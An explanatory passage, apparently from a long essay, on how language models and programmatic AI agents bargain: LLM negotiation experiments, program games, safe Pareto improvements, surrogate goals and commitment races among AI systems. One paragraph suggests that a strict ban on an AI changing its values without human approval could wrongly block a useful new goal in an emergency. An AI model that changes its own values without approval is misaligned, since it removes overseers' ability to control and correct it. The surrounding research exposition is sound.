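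Even the self-play results don't establish that the models follow different fairness rules. A model might be better at arguing for a buyer than for a seller. In Liang and Xu's main design, the discount factors given to the agents also explained 90% of the variation in shares, far more than model tier did. Patience gives a player bargaining power in the alternating-offers model, but a rule that only compared the two sides' profits would ignore it.

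### Bargaining skill

Other experiments mainly measure how well models negotiate. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of the remaining gain per round as a buyer and got only 24.3% of the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up 43% per round as a seller and kept 72.6%, but it closed 91.7% of its deals, the lowest rate of any seller. OpenAI's o3 made ambitious opening offers and then conceded enough to close. These figures don't show whether a model that concedes quickly is being generous, since it may just be poor at bargaining.

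In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied how models concede. They had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty, and gave each side random priorities. They scored each player's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal contract). Buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45.

Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted made the seller worse off. Its average fell to 0.40, and the buyer's rose to 0.72. The seller's reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it used this knowledge to make concessions instead of asking for something in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

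On this scale, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give both sides the same score, so agents that followed it would not produce a lasting gap between buyers and sellers. The agreements were also well away from the Nash solution. But the agents knew at most a rough ranking of each other's priorities and could not have calculated either solution, so their failure to reach one doesn't mean that they would reject it.

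In such bargaining, people may habitually propose one-for-one trades where the models do not. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and groups of language models then played the same games. Most chips were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. People tended to propose trading one chip for one chip, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one.

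In the version with three kinds of chip, GPT-4o still achieved 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 59% for people. One-for-one trades resemble the equal splits of chips and tickets in earlier experiments, where people equalised the numbers they could see. The models date from 2024 and played only against copies of themselves, so we can't tell whether newer models share the human habit, or how the 2024 models would have done against people.

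Two users can prompt the same model to bargain in quite different styles, just as two companies could give the same learning algorithm different fairness rules. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Warmth was important to success, while dominant tactics helped an agent claim more of the value in the deals it made.

### What a direct test would need

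None of these studies tests which rule a model follows when the payoffs are unequal and both sides know them. The coordination games that Akata's and Buscemi's teams used to study turn-taking don't test it either, because their payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10) are mirror images, so every rule that treats the players alike leads to equal turns.

The two-venue game would give a more direct test. A researcher could show a model the payoffs (5, 1) and (2, 2), ask what probability a shared coin should give B, then multiply player 2's payoffs by four and ask again. The answer would change only under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, so the model's two answers together would help show which rule it follows.

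The model would have to answer in both roles, because one that recommends B as player 1 and S as player 2 is just favoring itself. It should also play the game against models from other developers, without a coin or messages, because it may recommend one rule and follow another when it plays, and its partner's payoff depends on how it plays.

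## Programs that keep their demands but avoid the cost of conflict

Agents that follow different fairness rules may still be able to read each other's code. In a program game, the players write programs and submit them at the same time. Each program then reads the other's code and chooses an action.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once if the players submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. A program that R. Preston McAfee described in 1984 cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 2.

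In the two-venue game, the same method works for every fairness rule. Suppose both friends submit a program that checks whether the two codes match. If they match, the program follows a shared coin with a 2/3 chance of B. If they don't, it holds the other friend to their maximin payoff. Neither friend gains by submitting something else, so the Nash solution is an equilibrium. With a 6/11 chance of B instead, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is an equilibrium too, and the same goes for any other coin. But if player 1 submits the first program and player 2 the second, the codes differ and the programs punish each other, as the players do in the repeated game when their schedules clash.

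The friends may also be unable to agree on a program beforehand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that people can't tell whether a deal benefits both sides unless they agree on what would happen without it. A fair coin gives the friends expected payoffs of (3.5, 1.5). If player 1 is confident that they would otherwise meet at B, she expects 5, and if player 2 is confident that they would otherwise meet at S, he expects 2, so both reject the coin.

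Programs that can read each other can still clash if both players have already submitted stubborn ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that must choose the same time for a meeting. The first slot is worth (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1), and there is no meeting if they choose different slots. A program that insists on its owner's favourite gets 3 if the other gives in, while one that always accepts the other's favourite gets 1. Insisting is therefore better if the other gives in with a probability above 1/3. If both players believe the probability is that high, both insist and get nothing.

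### Replacing the clash

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how players bargain that leaves both at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for players who can't predict how their delegates will bargain. Players usually need such predictions to decide which game to play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) notes that whether two people should play chicken or take $5 each depends on how they would play chicken. Players can accept a safe Pareto improvement without such a prediction because it improves some outcomes and makes none worse.

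Suppose two companies use programs to divide 100, and each program claims either 60 or 40. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each company gets what its program claimed. If both programs claim 60, the companies go to court, and legal costs leave them with 10 each. The companies then agree that if both programs claim 60, they will use a mediator, who is cheaper than court and leaves them with 30 each. The programs make the same claims as before.

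| Claims | With the court | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim 60 | (10, 10) | (30, 30) |
| Player 1 claims 60, player 2 claims 40 | (60, 40) | (60, 40) |
| Player 1 claims 40, player 2 claims 60 | (40, 60) | (40, 60) |
| Both claim 40 | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |

Each company gains 20 whenever the programs clash and loses nothing otherwise. Suppose player 2's program always claims 60 and player 1's does so half the time. The average payoffs rise from (25, 35) to (35, 45), so both companies gain 10 and player 2 stays 10 ahead. The companies don't have to agree on whether 50–50, 60–40 or some other split is fair.

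### Keeping the claims unchanged

The companies can lose this benefit if the programs claim 60 more often because a clash costs less. With the court, claiming 60 is better than claiming 40 only if the other program's chance of claiming 60 is below 40%. With the mediator, that threshold rises to 67%.

In one equilibrium, both programs randomise. With the court, each claims 60 two fifths of the time and averages 40. If they keep claiming 60 this often after the companies hire the mediator, they clash 16% of the time and average 43.2. But if they adjust to the new equilibrium, each claims 60 two thirds of the time, they clash 44% of the time, and the average falls back to 40. If only player 2's program changes, and it always claims 60, player 1's average falls to 36, so player 1 would have done better to refuse the mediator.

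Oesterheld and Conitzer propose having the delegates bargain as if a clash were still as harmful as before. In their example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. If both send an army to claim it, the war gives each a payoff of −3. The countries can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home, but to treat rival claims as if they still gave each side −3. Rival claims then give each country a real payoff of 1. The countries could get the delegates to act this way by paying them according to the old payoffs.

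In the only symmetric equilibrium, each country claims the desert a quarter of the time, so both claim it one time in sixteen. Replacing war with the harmless outcome raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an action if another is better for them whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the zero point and unit of each player's payoffs. The second assumption resembles scale invariance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use it to improve outcomes other than the clash, as in this version of chicken.

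| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

The players each write down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement turns the two notes into actions and payments. The extra payoff comes from an action that player 2 would never choose without the agreement, because it gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 1 can then pay player 2 a share. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the new game is the old one in different units. If the players treat the two games alike, both do at least as well as before, and in most cases better.

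People may play a game differently once its payoffs are rescaled. If the payoffs are in dollars, someone who would rather crash than accept $1 while the other player gets $5 might accept $3. Roth and Malouf's subjects also divided chips differently when they knew what the chips were worth to each player. An artificial delegate that follows the egalitarian or utilitarian rule could also change its claims if the agreement rescales only one player's payoffs. The mediator avoids this problem if the programs keep bargaining with the original payoffs.

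### When each side wants to join

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can make any safe Pareto improvement an equilibrium of the program game if the original way of playing gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to. Each player submits a program that uses the new arrangement if the other program is identical and plays aggressively otherwise. Neither player then gains by switching programs alone, but a player who is unsure what the other will submit also needs a reason to choose this program.

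DiGiovanni and colleagues look for that reason in programs that can renegotiate. Such a program first works out what would happen if both sides kept to their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they keep to the original strategies. A player expects to lose nothing by adding this step, as long as the other program doesn't punish the offer to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects neither to gain nor lose from the step will add it.

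The programs could still fail to propose the same improvement. To make agreement more likely, each can submit a list of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, a shared procedure chooses an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee both players at least a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those on the Pareto frontier. When the companies' programs can claim only 60 or 40, the efficient outcomes are 60–40, 40–60 and lotteries between them, so each company's minimum is 40.

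Player 1's program can list every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 40 and player 1 between 40 and 60. Player 2's program can list every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 40 and player 2 between 40 and 60. The only outcome on both lists is (40, 40), so it replaces the clash. Both players prefer it to the mediator's (30, 30). Player 1's list gives player 2 no more than giving in would, so player 1 has no reason to fear that it will encourage player 2 to insist on 60.

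But if any division of 100 is possible, the efficient outcomes include 100–0 and 0–100. Each company's minimum is then 0, which is less than it already gets in court. The guarantee is strongest when each player's worst efficient outcome is still fairly good for that player.

The main assumption is that each player is certain that adding these outcomes to their own list won't lead the other player to remove outcomes that would have been better for the player adding them. The other player may still add outcomes of the same kind. This certainty is plausible if the other player examines exactly what has changed, but less so if they respond to something cruder, such as whether their opponent renegotiates at all.

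The players can't count on more than the minimum. Suppose they renegotiate over many rounds, and each round must improve the outcome for both. If each expects the other to make a generous offer in the last round, each makes only tiny concessions before then, and they can finish barely above the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how many rounds there are.

### Claims locked in before bargaining

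Even a good arrangement for handling clashes fails if the players rule it out in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues' research group, gives an example in an undated research agenda that cites papers from 2026. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to claim 60% of a resource. If each takes some time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before discovering that their claims are incompatible.

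A player could promise to withdraw its claim if the other player has made an incompatible one. But announcing this gives the other player a reason to claim more and wait for the withdrawal, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

A party that commits to claiming 60 can still use the mediator after a clash, unless it has also committed to going to court whatever the other side proposes. The agenda therefore warns against hasty commitments that leave no room for a safe Pareto improvement later. Developers could also rule out such an improvement by accident. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a useful new goal in an emergency when nobody is available to approve it.

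Expecting a mediator can also affect what a player claims. The agenda distinguishes two ways to rule out bolder claims. Under participation independence, a player claims the same amount whether or not the other player joins. Under foreknowledge independence, that amount must also be what the player would have claimed had they known from the start that the other wouldn't join.

A company could satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence by telling its program to claim 60 from everyone because it expects most companies to use the mediator. If it had known that the other company would refuse, it would have claimed only 50. Participation independence is enough for DiGiovanni and colleagues' results, given their other assumptions, but the agenda leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is also needed. Foreknowledge independence matters to companies that don't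 use the mediator, because higher claims would take them to court more often.

The order of decisions also matters for surrogate goals, which aim to make threats less harmful. Suppose Bob, the hot-dog seller with the button, can pay $10 to press it and destroy $100 of Alice's income. Alice has her agent treat a worthless token as if it mattered as much as the $100, and Bob can destroy the token for $9. If the agent gives in to threats against the token as often as it would to threats against her income, Bob prefers to threaten the token. He gets paid just as often, and when the agent refuses, carrying out the threat costs him $1 less and Alice loses nothing she values. The surrogate goal leaves Bob with all the bargaining power the button gives him, unlike the ROSE value, which ignores the button.

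But if Alice first decides how often to refuse threats, knowing that only the token will be at risk, she has little reason to give in. Bob would then go back to threatening her income. The agenda therefore suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making other commitments about how to bargain.

All of this is still at the research stage. The agenda lists several doubts about DiGiovanni and colleagues' results, including whether they hold when one player commits first. According to the agenda, one of their algorithms also needs reworking because it offers a fallback even to players who bargain more aggressively, which they could exploit. Each program must also verify how the other would have bargained if they had not joined, which is much harder than checking what it actually did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that players can verify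 afterwards, which may be easier to use in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models recognise and preserve opportunities for safe Pareto improvements. So far, it reports only an informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about them.

A player might also prefer a strategy other than the original or its safe improvement. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for such improvements. A company that compares the mediator only with the court should choose the mediator, but it may prefer to commit to claiming 60 if it can do so first. The other company would then do best to accept 40, but Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people often retaliate against unfair commitments, even when this leaves them worse off.

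### Who gets how much

Safe Pareto improvements don't settle how to divide the gains from cooperation. The companies could replace the court outcome of 10 each with 30 each, 60–40 or 40–60, all of which are better for both. If each insists on the replacement that suits it best, they are back in the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can still gain by accepting whatever safe improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. But if player 1 always accepts 40–60 after a clash, player 2 gets 60 whenever it claims 60, and only a promise to keep its claims unchanged stops it from claiming 60 every time.

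An outcome that is already efficient can't be safely improved, however unequal it is. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the players could get (3, 3), but their delegates might instead settle on (4, 0) or (0, 4). If these two are equally likely, each player gets 2 on average, so both would do better on average by agreeing on (3, 3) in advance. But that agreement is not a safe Pareto improvement, because a player who would have got 4 would get 3 instead.

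In the two-venue game, the friends' minimum payoffs are (2, 1). A shared lottery gives them exactly these payoffs if it sends them both to B with probability 1/4, both to S with probability 3/8, and to different venues otherwise. Both friends do better under this lottery than if they always miss each other. Every coin that chooses between B and S gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 1, so guaranteeing these minimums doesn't rule out any of those coins.
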